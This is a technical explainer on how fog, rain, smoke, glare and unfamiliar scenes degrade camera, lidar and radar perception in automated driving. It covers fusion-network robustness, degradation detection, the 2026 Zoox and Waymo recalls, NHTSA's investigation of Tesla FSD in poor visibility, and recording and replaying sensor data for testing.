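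Rain affects radar more than fog does, because a raindrop one or two millimetres across is a sizeable fraction of the radar's 4 mm wavelength. Heavy rain weakens echoes from distant objects and adds some clutter, but it usually degrades radar much less than lidar.

Falling snow creates false points in lidar data, as rain does, and the flakes hide small parts of the camera image. Dry flakes have little effect on radar, but wet snow packed onto its cover can block it. Even after it stops falling, snow changes the scene by hiding lane markings and kerbs, narrowing the road and altering the outline of parked cars. On the following sunny day, all three sensors work very well, but the street may look quite unlike the network's training data.

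### Smoke and dust

Smoke and dust weaken light much as fog does, but they form clouds with edges, so the loss depends on the total amount of material along the line of sight. A smoke cloud 5 m thick with a $\beta$ of 0.6 per metre leaves 5% of an object's contrast, the same as 50 m of the fog in the earlier example. A driver may see clearly up to the cloud and almost nothing beyond it.

Bijelic and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which laser scanners detected airborne dust instead of the obstacles behind it. One of the lidars they tested was based on a design for combine harvesters, with a modified lens and a tinted cover to cope with dust. It produced less clutter in fog than its sister model but had a shorter range. Hahner and colleagues mention that exhaust fumes can cause similar noise.

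The survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) rates the effect of fog and smoke on millimetre-wave radar as negligible, and says they affect lidar more than any other sensor. The evidence is weaker for smoke than for fog. In one of the smoke experiments the survey covers, the researchers imitated smoke by deleting lidar scans, which reproduces the missing points but not the false points that smoke also causes.

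### Glare and darkness

When the sun is low behind a pedestrian, the camera pixels around her reach their maximum value, and her outline can vanish into a white patch even in clear air. A similar effect occurs when a car leaves a tunnel, until the camera adjusts its exposure. Sunlight also contains the infrared wavelengths that lidars use, so it adds noise to their measurements and somewhat reduces their range. Sunlight does not affect radar. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system performs when glare, fog or dust reduces visibility.

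In darkness a camera collects too little light, and the amount reaching each pixel varies randomly. If a pixel catches $N$ photons on average, the variation is about $\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 photons by day the noise is 1%, so a coat 5% darker than the hedge behind it stands out. With 100 photons at night the noise is 10%, which hides the coat. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects. A cyclist crossing at 10 m/s moves 20 cm during a 20-millisecond exposure. Lidar and radar emit their own light or radio waves, so they work as well at night as by day.

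| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar at 77 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls exponentially with distance | Returns weaken over both directions, with false points near the car | Almost unaffected |
| Rain | Drops on the lens, reflections from the road | False points from drops, few points from wet roads | Somewhat weaker in heavy rain |
| Snow | Flakes hide details, lying snow hides markings | False points from flakes | Little affected if the cover stays clear |
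| Smoke and dust | Sudden loss of contrast at the cloud's edge | The cloud can look solid and hide objects | Almost unaffected |
| Low sun | Saturated pixels | Added noise, shorter range | Unaffected |
| Darkness | Noise and blur | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Radar delivers few points and places objects imprecisely in any weather, although this table makes it look like the obvious choice for bad weather. *RADE-Net* (2026), a detector that uses radar alone, outperformed lidar-based detectors in almost all kinds of bad weather but still had trouble telling a saloon car from a bus or lorry, because they reflect radar similarly.

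Recent experiments disagree on how useful lidar is in bad weather. In the simulated scenes of *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a system with lidar and cameras did best in clear weather and rain, but its average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, dropped to 33 in fog. A radar-camera system reached 65 in one of the fog settings. *RAF* (2026) found that adding lidar to a radar-camera detector in adverse weather raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4, while adding a camera to lidar and radar sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The two results are compatible if "adverse weather" mostly means conditions milder than thick fog, because a score averaged over all bad weather is a poor guide to performance at a visibility of 50 m.

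### Recordings of real bad weather

Researchers have recorded real bad weather, but not much of it. Panwar and colleagues list the main collections:

- Seeing Through Fog covers about 10,000 km of driving with cameras, lidar, radar and infrared sensors, and has about 100,000 labels from natural fog and snow.
- The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset has 7,000 frames and concentrates on snow.
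- ACDC has 4,006 camera images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, each with a clear-weather picture for reference. About 1,000 of them show fog.
- Foggy Driving has 101 images, enough for a small test but not for training.

By comparison, nuScenes holds 1.4 million camera images. Researchers can't arrange natural fog with a visibility of exactly 50 m, so these collections contain whatever density occurred on the day. Traffic and light also change with the weather. In *RADE-Net*'s comparison, for example, all the radar-based detectors scored notably better in bad weather than in normal conditions. Snow can't improve a radar's view, so the bad-weather scenes were probably easier in some other respect, such as having fewer vehicles. Isolating the effect of weather requires the same scene with and without it, which is one reason researchers add artificial fog and snow to clear recordings.

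### Clear images of unfamiliar scenes

A network can also fail on a sharp picture taken in good light if its training data lacked similar scenes. For example, a network trained on American suburbs may fail on narrow streets full of motor scooters. The training data may also contain no images of an overturned lorry, a flooded road, or a motorway whose lanes shift to the other carriageway during repairs.

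Statisticians call one form of this **covariate shift**. If $x$ is an input and $y$ the correct answer for it, covariate shift means

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$$

The mix of inputs changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same. An overturned lorry is an obstacle in the training city and everywhere else, but the network has had no chance to learn this.

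Other shifts change the correct output for the same image. On an empty two-lane road, a car should drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, the two cities in nuScenes. Training on more images of empty roads will not teach the network which side is correct, so it also needs its location as an input.

Under covariate shift a network can be wrong and report high confidence. Many classifiers compute a raw score $z_k$ for each class they know and convert the scores into percentages with the softmax function:

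$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the pale roof of an overturned lorry fills the lane, the network might give it raw scores of 6 for "background", 2 for "vehicle" and 1 for "pedestrian", which the softmax turns into 98% for "background". This percentage compares the known classes with one another and does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. Because the percentages must add up to 100, the network cannot indicate that none of the classes fits.

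Testing a network on data similar to its training images does not show whether its confidence scores are reliable on very different images. A team might find that the network is right in 98% of the cases where its confidence score is 98%, and that result would be correct for the test data. But training adjusted the network's parameters only to give good answers on the training images. The same parameters still produce scores for very different images, but training did nothing to make those scores accurate.

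Fog adds a loss of information to this problem, and an experiment by Panwar and colleagues helps to separate the two effects. They trained an image detector on clear simulated scenes and tested it on the same scenes with and without fog. Its score fell from 0.692 in clear air to 0.272 in the densest fog, where it found a quarter of the vehicles. A second detector of the same design, trained on scenes with that fog, scored 0.647. The foggy images therefore contained most of the information needed to detect the vehicles, but the first detector had not learned to use it. Panwar and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to vehicles between 50 and 100 m away, which the dense fog hides.

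That split between unfamiliarity and lost information is only approximate, because fog also hides distracting background. At a visibility of 100 m, the fog-trained detector scored 0.716, higher than the clear-weather one. The scenes were simulated and contained no pedestrians, who are smaller and would probably fade from view sooner.

### A fire in Las Vegas and a flood in San Antonio

Two recalls of driverless taxis in 2026 involved scenes of this kind. Both companies left the field for the cause blank in the safety defect reports they had to file with NHTSA, the US regulator, so the reports show what the cars did but not whether missing training data contributed.

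On 20 June, an empty vehicle from Zoox, which Amazon owns, came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The scene was in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Firefighters had not yet placed cones, according to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote operator. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events.

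Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. It recalled all 105 vehicles. As an interim measure, it strengthened its procedures for keeping vehicles away from fires, and on 15 July it released software that improves how the vehicles detect and respond to heavy smoke.

The other recall covers up to 3,791 vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April.

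In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says its car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The stated defect is that on faster roads the vehicle may slow down but not stop when it detects a potentially untraversable flooded lane. A test that scored only the detection of water would have passed this car, so the test also has to check how the car responds.

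As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain. From 20 April it used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after another car drove into a flooded street. In November, Waymo suspended service in San Francisco, where cars had stopped in the water and blocked traffic. The recalled software did not make cars stop, but stopping in the middle of a flooded crossing creates a different hazard.

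### Closed lanes

Roadworks alter a layout that the car may know from its map and earlier trips. In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones that closed a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both.

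That "and/or" covers two different problems: failing to recognise a construction zone, which requires better perception, and recognising the zone but entering it to avoid something else, which requires different priorities in planning. Waymo's June update addressed both and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

By November Waymo was again recalling cars over closed motorway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. California had barred Waymo from the state's motorways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped using motorways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over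 closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

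## How networks react to bad input, and how they detect it

A driving network produces an output for any input. It runs the same calculations on an old image, or one obscured by fog or mud, as on a clear one. Its list of objects still arrives on time and in the right format, so the planner can't detect poor input from the format.

### Misses, phantoms and shifted boxes

In fog, the detector may miss the pedestrian at dusk. This is usually the most dangerous error, because the planner then keeps the car at speed. Tracking software can cover a short gap in detection by assuming she keeps walking as before, but only if the network has already detected her.

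Bad input can also make a network detect objects that don't exist, such as a "vehicle" in the points that fog returns to a lidar. The car then brakes on an empty road, and the driver behind may hit it. Bad input can also put a real object in the wrong place, as when a misaligned camera makes a stopped car appear outside the lane it is blocking.

Detectors attach a confidence score to each object, and the software usually discards objects that score below a threshold, such as 0.5. These scores do not always fall as the input gets worse. A missed pedestrian is not on the list of detected objects, so it has no score. A phantom caused by headlights reflected in a wet road can score 0.9 because the reflection looks like headlights. A cyclist whose box is a metre too far left can still score 0.95 if the score only rates how likely the object is to be a cyclist.

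### How a fusion network loses what its cameras still see

Combining sensors should prevent many of these errors, since fog or a fault rarely affects all of them equally, but whether it does depends on how the network combines them. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yu, Tao and colleagues, gives the example of two cars side by side on a rainy day, a white one with a normal set of lidar points and a black one with almost none. The paper distinguishes early, deep and late fusion.

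In early fusion, the software attaches image data to lidar points before the detector processes them. If the black car returns no points, the software doesn't look up the pixels that show it, so the detector never receives them.

In deep fusion, separate networks first convert the images and the lidar points into grids of numbers, called features, often laid out as a map seen from above. A further network combines the two grids and finds the objects. The image data on the black car can reach this last stage, but training may have given them little weight. Suppose it computes a score for each cell of the map from the lidar evidence $L$ and the camera evidence $C$, each between 0 and 1:

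$$s = 0.8L + 0.3C$$

The network reports an object if the score $s$ exceeds 0.5. When both sensors detect the car clearly, the score is 1.1. Without the camera it is 0.8, which is still enough. Without the lidar it is 0.3, so the network reports nothing, even though the camera evidence is as strong as it can be.

Training tends to produce such weights because lidar's precise distances predict the labelled boxes better than camera images do. If both sensors work in every training example, training never penalises the network for depending on one of them. In real networks, which have millions of weights, an empty lidar grid can also give the later layers combinations of numbers that never occurred in training, and the results are unpredictable.

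In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the software merges the two lists of objects. If the lidar fails, the camera's list remains. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but note that developers can't easily train the whole chain together and have three modules to maintain.

They tested networks on altered nuScenes data. The table gives each network's average precision.

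| Network | Sensors | All working | No lidar points | Lidar sees only 120° ahead | Only the front camera left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 56.8 | 0 | 15.6 | – |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.9 | – | – | 3.3 |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9 | 0 | 13.3 | 31.6 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0 | 0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9 | 0 | 20.3 | 64.4 |

Without lidar points, all three fusion networks scored zero, even with six working cameras. DETR3D scored 34.9 using only cameras, so the images contained enough information to find many of the objects. When the lidar view was narrowed to 120°, a third of a full circle, TransFusion kept slightly less than a third of its score, which suggests that here too it found very little in directions covered only by cameras.

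In another test, Yu and colleagues gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points and left the images untouched. TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 34.6. Freezing half of the lidar frames had about the same effect, while freezing half of the camera frames lowered the score by only one point.

MVX-Net also performed poorly when it lost camera data. With a perfect lidar but only the front camera, it scored 17.5, far below the 56.8 of CenterPoint, which uses no camera. Yu and colleagues propose that losing one sensor should never make a fusion network worse than a network built for the remaining sensor alone. MVX-Net failed this standard both when it lost lidar data and when it lost camera data.

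Two other early studies were more encouraging. *RoboBEV* (2023) degraded only the camera images and found that a fusion network still beat its lidar-only version under most of the alterations. *BEVFusion* (2022) used separate streams for the two sensors, and adding the camera stream raised the score by 15.5 points when the lidar received no reflections from objects. That network also scored highest in Yu and colleagues' version of this test, at 39.2, well below its normal 67.9. Several people worked on both the BEVFusion paper and Yu and colleagues' paper, and the latter's table for a complete loss of lidar does not include BEVFusion.

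### Training with sensors removed

The obvious remedy is to leave out data from some sensors during training. If some examples lack lidar data, the weights 0.8 and 0.3 cause missed detections in those examples, and training raises the camera's weight until the camera alone can support a detection.

In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) used each training example three times: with both sensors, with lidar only and with the camera only. They shuffled the resulting examples before training. One shared network processes the average of the two sensors' features when both are available, and otherwise the features of the remaining sensor. The older design they modified places the two sets of features side by side, which leaves part of the input empty when a sensor is missing. That design is also called BEVFusion, but it is a different network from the one Yu and colleagues tested.

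| Sensors available | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 66.9 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| Lidar only | 56.4 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| Camera only | 1.1 | 35.0 | 20.0 |

The new training didn't reduce average precision with both sensors working, and the network now loses only about three points without its cameras. The camera-only score rose from 1.1 to 20, but it is still well below that of UniBEV, an earlier design. Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV benefits from the way it selects image features before converting them to the map view.

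Damaged sensors are harder to handle than missing ones. Essl and colleagues measured each network's score on damaged data as a percentage of its score on clean data. Averaged over five kinds of damage at three severities, the results were 76.8% for SB-BEVFusion, 76.6% for UniBEV and 74.9% for BEVFusion. These differences are small, although Essl and colleagues claim a substantial improvement in their abstract. UniBEV did clearly better when many lidar beams were missing.

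SB-BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in position and size, was 0.696 with no camera and 0.357 with severe "camera fog". If the lidar data were left clear, as that label suggests, the network would have done almost twice as well by ignoring the camera. But it switches to lidar alone only when something marks the camera as unavailable, and a foggy camera still delivers images.

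*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) describes several other recent designs that try to avoid this all-or-nothing switch. MoME sends each candidate object to a camera expert, a lidar expert or one that uses both. ModalPatch leaves the detector unchanged and predicts a sensor's missing features from earlier frames, which presumably can't supply features for a pedestrian who appeared after the sensor failed. The paper's own method corrects damaged features before fusion. The paper also warns against ranking such methods by their published scores, since the research teams used different faults, severities and scoring software.

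### Giving each patch of the image its own weight

Mud on one corner of a lens can leave the rest of the picture usable. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate reliability separately for each small area of the camera image and the lidar map in their August preprint, *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*.

During training, their software adds one of eight simulated faults to a camera image or one of five to a lidar scan. It also records how badly it has damaged each pixel, as a number $M$ from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). The network learns to output a variance $V$, a measure of its own uncertainty, and training pulls this variance towards

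$$V_{\text{target}} = V_{\text{clean}}\, e^{\alpha M}$$

For most outputs, $\alpha$ is 3. The target variance is then about 4.5 times the clean pixel's variance for a half-damaged pixel, and about 20 times for a destroyed one. This trains the network directly to recognize damage, without people having to label it.

The fusion stage multiplies the features in each area by $e^{-\eta V}$, where $V$ is the uncertainty in that area and $\eta$ is a positive number set by training, so greater uncertainty always means less weight. It then splits the total weight between the two sensors according to their overall uncertainty. Each sensor gets at least 15%, because even a badly degraded camera may still capture a traffic light.

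Tao and colleagues had the system drive 36 simulated routes with persistent faults. The driving score combines the percentage of the route completed with penalties for infractions. With a corrupted camera, their system scored 42.6 and TransFuser, an established fusion network, scored 32.1. With a corrupted lidar, the scores were 44.9 and 36.4, and with both corrupted, they were 38.2 and 24.5.

Those gains are promising but not firmly established. All the driving was simulated, and Tao and colleagues averaged three runs whose scores varied by 5 to 7 points. Most of the test faults came from the same catalogue as the training faults, although the routes were new and the faults were sometimes more severe.

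A damaged camera degraded TransFuser's performance more than a damaged lidar did, the reverse of what Yu and colleagues found for most fusion networks in their detection tests. A car in traffic needs the camera to read traffic lights, which a lidar can't do. The sensor a network depends on most therefore varies with the task, and a team can't infer it from the car's sensor list.

### Ways to recognise degraded data

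Adjusting the weights helps only while enough good data remain. The car also needs **degradation detection**, a function that recognises when sensor data have become too poor to rely on.

Sensor self-checks are the simplest form of detection. They detect a stalled image counter or a laser with too little power, but they miss bad input from a working sensor, such as a camera pointed at a fog bank.

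A **blockage classifier** is a network trained on images from dirty, wet or dazzled lenses. It scores the whole image or each part of it, and the software reacts when a score crosses a threshold. The soiling detectors trained on WoodScape work this way. Tesla appears to use something similar, since NHTSA has asked it for the training data, thresholds and error counts of two functions called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". A blockage classifier can detect only the conditions that its training images represent well enough, so it has the same weakness as the network it monitors.

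Comparing sensors can expose poor visibility as well as calibration drift. If a radar repeatedly measures a large object 45 m ahead and the camera's detector finds nothing there, either the camera has missed the object or the radar echo is a ghost. Comparing cameras with each other is less useful in fog, because they all lose contrast together and their detectors may all miss the same object.

Some networks output their own uncertainty. One approach runs a network several times with small random changes and measures how much the answers differ, but Tao and colleagues consider this too slow for driving. Their system computes the uncertainty in a single pass. In 12 of 13 simulated faults, the uncertainty rose to at least 3.2 times its value on clean input, and it reached 37.5 times when the camera signal was lost. It barely changed, at 1.1 times, under a mild shift in colour, and Tao and colleagues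 didn't measure whether that shift affected the driving. The system also outputs the uncertainty of the whole planned path, which a separate safety controller could use to slow the car.

An **out-of-distribution score** measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. A common method takes the list of features $f$ that the network computes from an image and measures its distance from the average $\mu$ of the training images:

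$$D = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, so a large deviation in a feature that varies widely adds little to the distance. If a single feature averages 10 and typically varies by 2, a value of 18 has a distance of 4, which would be very unusual.

An input can score as highly unusual without being dangerous, since many distribution shifts are harmless. The score can also stay low in dangerous conditions. Dense fog might not raise it at all if the training data contain plenty of dense fog, even though a pedestrian 60 m away is invisible in every one of those images.

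### The price of a sensitive alarm

All of these methods need a threshold. Suppose a fleet drives 1,000 hours, and visibility is too poor for the system during 10 of them. A sensitive detector recognises 95% of the bad time but also reacts during 2% of the good time. It produces 9.5 hours of justified alarms and almost 20 hours of false ones. With a stricter threshold, it might recognise 70% of the bad time and react during only 0.1% of the good time. False alarms fall to about an hour, but the fleet drives for three hours without a warning in conditions the system can't handle.

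A driver who gets two false warnings for every real one will learn to ignore them, and if the car brakes each time, the false alarms are themselves a hazard. NHTSA spent four years examining unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas and closed the evaluation on 2 July 2026 because of the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency did not blame the braking on degradation detection, but the case shows why a manufacturer may want to make its software less sensitive.

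Software can suppress brief false alarms by waiting until the score has stayed high for, say, two seconds, but a car at motorway speed covers 60 m in that time.

### Fifty metres of sight at 30 m/s

Consider a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that can detect obstacles up to 50 m away. It reaches the edge of what it can currently see in 1.7 seconds. To stop, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

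where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before braking and $a$ the deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road gives about 7 m/s². Even with no delay at all, the car needs 64 m, so it will hit a stationary obstacle that first becomes visible at 50 m.

| Delay before braking | Speed at impact after 50 m, starting from 108 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop within 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 km/h | 95 km/h |
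| 0.5 s | 73 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 104 km/h | 65 km/h |

The half-second delay might suit an automated system. The delay in the last row is closer to that of a driver who has to notice a warning, look up and brake, and it leaves almost no braking before the impact. At this speed, a warning given when the obstacle appears is therefore too late to be useful, so the system has to recognise the poor visibility before then.

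Ideally, the system slows the car before it enters the fog. Slowing from 108 to 65 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 144 m, so the system has to detect the fog bank from at least that far away. If it detects the fog only once the car is inside, the car must brake harder, and traffic behind may be unable to see it.

Slowing down is the most useful first response, because it shortens the stopping distance while the system gathers more evidence. An assistance system can also warn the driver and hand over control, but this takes time and requires an attentive driver. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it has to continue slowly, leave the road or stop. Stopping in a motorway lane in fog could cause a collision, and degraded sensors may make it hard to find a better place to stop.

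### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to move away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, and as part of that change it added a degradation detection system in a software update.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA summary that closed this first stage, lists nine crashes, one of which killed one person. It classes two of the nine as injury incidents but lists only one injured person, so the fatal crash is probably one of those two.

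The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla later concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA doesn't explain what "affected" means, so we can't assume the update would have prevented those three. By Tesla's estimate, it would apparently have made no difference to the other six.

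In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher.

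On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a required step before the agency can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. NHTSA wrote that the available data raise concerns about the degradation detection system, both as Tesla first deployed it and as later updated. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

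On 2 July, the day it closed the braking case, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them cover the quantities in the time budget above. The agency wants to know:

- the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare,
- the time from when an obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it,
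- the time from that recognition to an alert, and from the alert until the system disengages,
- which conditions of reduced visibility the system can't recognise at all.

NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less prominent alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to miss. The agency requested any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It also asked for the numbers of correct and false detections, and any trade-offs Tesla observed, for updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility.

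Other requests concern what Tesla has told the public. The letter quotes 15 statements, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD can operate "in all conditions" and one by Tesla that it can drive in whiteouts. Tesla has to state whether each is accurate. NHTSA also asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents on system performance.

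Tesla had until 12 August to reply and faced civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The case still appeared to be open in October and had not led to a recall when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) discussed it after another crash. On 13 October, a Tesla had driven into a closed section of motorway in California and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash can't yet be counted as evidence in this case.

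### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's strongest evidence is its record on the road. According to *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), from Teslarati, a news site that focuses on the company, Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between collisions that deploy an airbag when FSD is engaged, and puts the US average at about 699,000 miles. A fairer comparison is with manually driven Teslas that use active safety features, which go about 2.1 million miles between such collisions, so FSD goes 2.4 to 2.7 times as far.

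If that factor is right, it is a serious argument that cameras are enough for a system to be safe overall. But it compares a supervised system with unassisted drivers, possibly on different roads, rather than cameras with cameras plus radar. An average over all conditions also includes very little fog, so a system could halve crashes overall and still perform badly in the conditions NHTSA is investigating.

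There is also a technical case for using only cameras. People drive mainly by sight, and road signs, signals and lane markings are designed to be seen. A second kind of sensor adds cost, needs calibration and can produce its own false detections. It can also make a fusion network worse, as MVX-Net's results with missing cameras show. The vehicle detector that Panwar and colleagues trained on simulated fog found most of the vehicles that an ordinary detector had missed, so better training can replace part of what a radar would add.

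In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also said that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the technical details and test results. Working from raw light measurements could preserve differences in brightness that normal image processing discards, but it can't recover detail from saturated pixels or restore contrast lost in fog.

The argument for adding radar or lidar is that different sensors fail in different conditions. Fog that cuts a camera's view to 50 m hardly affects a radar, which can report a stopped lorry at 150 m. The radar may not identify the object as a lorry, but at 30 m/s, detecting a large stationary obstacle 100 m sooner gives the car about three more seconds to react. The system can also check the cameras against the radar without having to recognise fog in an image.

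Musk has reportedly conceded part of this. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, says he wrote in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He believed at the time that no satisfactory radar was available. It also says that Tesla engineers had warned about rain and sunlight blinding the cameras. Both accounts are second-hand. More recently, Musk acknowledged on X that small animals on dark roads are hard for the cameras to identify, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

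NHTSA has also requested test records and internal messages related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted during the first stage. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that radar helped, but it doesn't show what Tesla tested or how large the benefit was.

Adding a radar might not have prevented the nine crashes. A fusion network can give radar data too little weight, and software that ignores echoes from stationary objects to avoid false braking might also ignore a stopped car. A camera-only car could drive safely in fog if it slowed down early enough, as a careful human does. To do that, it must reliably detect when its cameras can't see well, and NHTSA suspects that this detection is inadequate.

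The most direct evidence would come from running comparable software with and without radar in the same fog, smoke and glare. Tesla may have some of this evidence, since it dropped radar in 2021. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation in reduced visibility from before and after the change, and for comparisons between versions and configurations.

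## Recording sensor data and replaying it exactly

To compare two software versions in the same fog, a team has to record the sensor data from a foggy drive and replay it to both. The recording must contain everything the software received on the road, and it is easy to leave something out. The replay must also deliver the data in the same way every time, which ordinary replay tools don't guarantee.

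### From the road to a verdict

A recorder in a test car makes the dusk clip by copying the data from each sensor. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) defines a driving recording as a log of all sensor data and module outputs, stored as messages in separate channels. Six cameras like those in nuScenes produce about 560 GB an hour if the recorder keeps raw values at 12 bits per pixel.

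All sensors and computers in the car need a common clock, and each message should record both when the sensor captured the data and when the data reached the software. Suppose the camera captures an image at 9.00 s that arrives at 9.06 s, and the lidar captures a sweep at 9.01 s that arrives at 9.02 s. Sensor fusion uses the capture times to align the image with the sweep. Replay uses the arrival times to deliver the sweep first, even though the image was captured earlier, because the software in the car received them in that order.

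The team also has to store the calibration file that was valid on the day of the recording. If a mechanic adjusts the camera a month later and the replay uses the newer file, the network's score drops because the calibration doesn't match the recorded data.

The recorder also has to save the speed, steering angle and rate of turn sent over the car's internal network, or bus, because the software uses them to correct lidar sweeps for the car's motion. It has to save the map version too and, in a driverless car, any instructions from remote staff.

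Annotators then add the ground-truth labels. Teams keep correcting these labels for years, and a correction can turn a pass into a fail even if the software hasn't changed. The labels therefore need their own version number, as do the scoring program and the libraries that run the network.

A replay log should record which calculation library actually ran, because it may differ from the one on the list of intended versions. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran image classifiers on small computers and used checksums to confirm that every device received identical images. In some runs, however, the software accepted their request for one library and silently used another. They discovered this in the run logs and excluded those runs from their evidence.

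ASAM's *Hardware Reprocessing / Data Replay* divides the work of testing among several people. A requirements engineer and a test manager set the pass criteria and identify the operational design domain. A test designer selects recordings that fall within that domain and chooses the software version and test platform. A test engineer runs the tests automatically and produces a report with the logs attached. A preview tool helps to investigate failures.

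For the dusk clip, the engineers might require the network to report the pedestrian by second 9.7, within 1 m of her labelled position. Version 7, which detected her at second 9.5, passes if its reported position is within that distance, and version 8 fails. The engineers have to choose the time limit before they see the results, or they may be tempted to move it.

### A data centre or the real control unit

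The data replay page is part of the blueprint in ASAM's *Test Specification Study Group Report 2022*. ASAM presents the blueprint as a starting point for matching test methods to test environments, and manufacturers can adapt it. The blueprint distinguishes two environments for data replay.

In software replay, the driving software runs on ordinary computers and reads the recording as files or messages. In hardware replay, the software runs on the control unit that goes into the car, and the test equipment feeds the recording into the unit's physical connections.

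Vector's *Data Replay*, a supplier's description of its own product, explains how camera recordings are replayed. An interface board sends the recorded video to the control unit in the format the camera would use. The equipment also plays back the recorded bus messages and simulates any that are missing. Otherwise, the control unit might wrongly register a failure in another part of the car and switch off the function under test.

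| | Software replay | Hardware replay |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on | Ordinary computers | The car's control unit |
| Speed | Faster or slower than real time | Real time |
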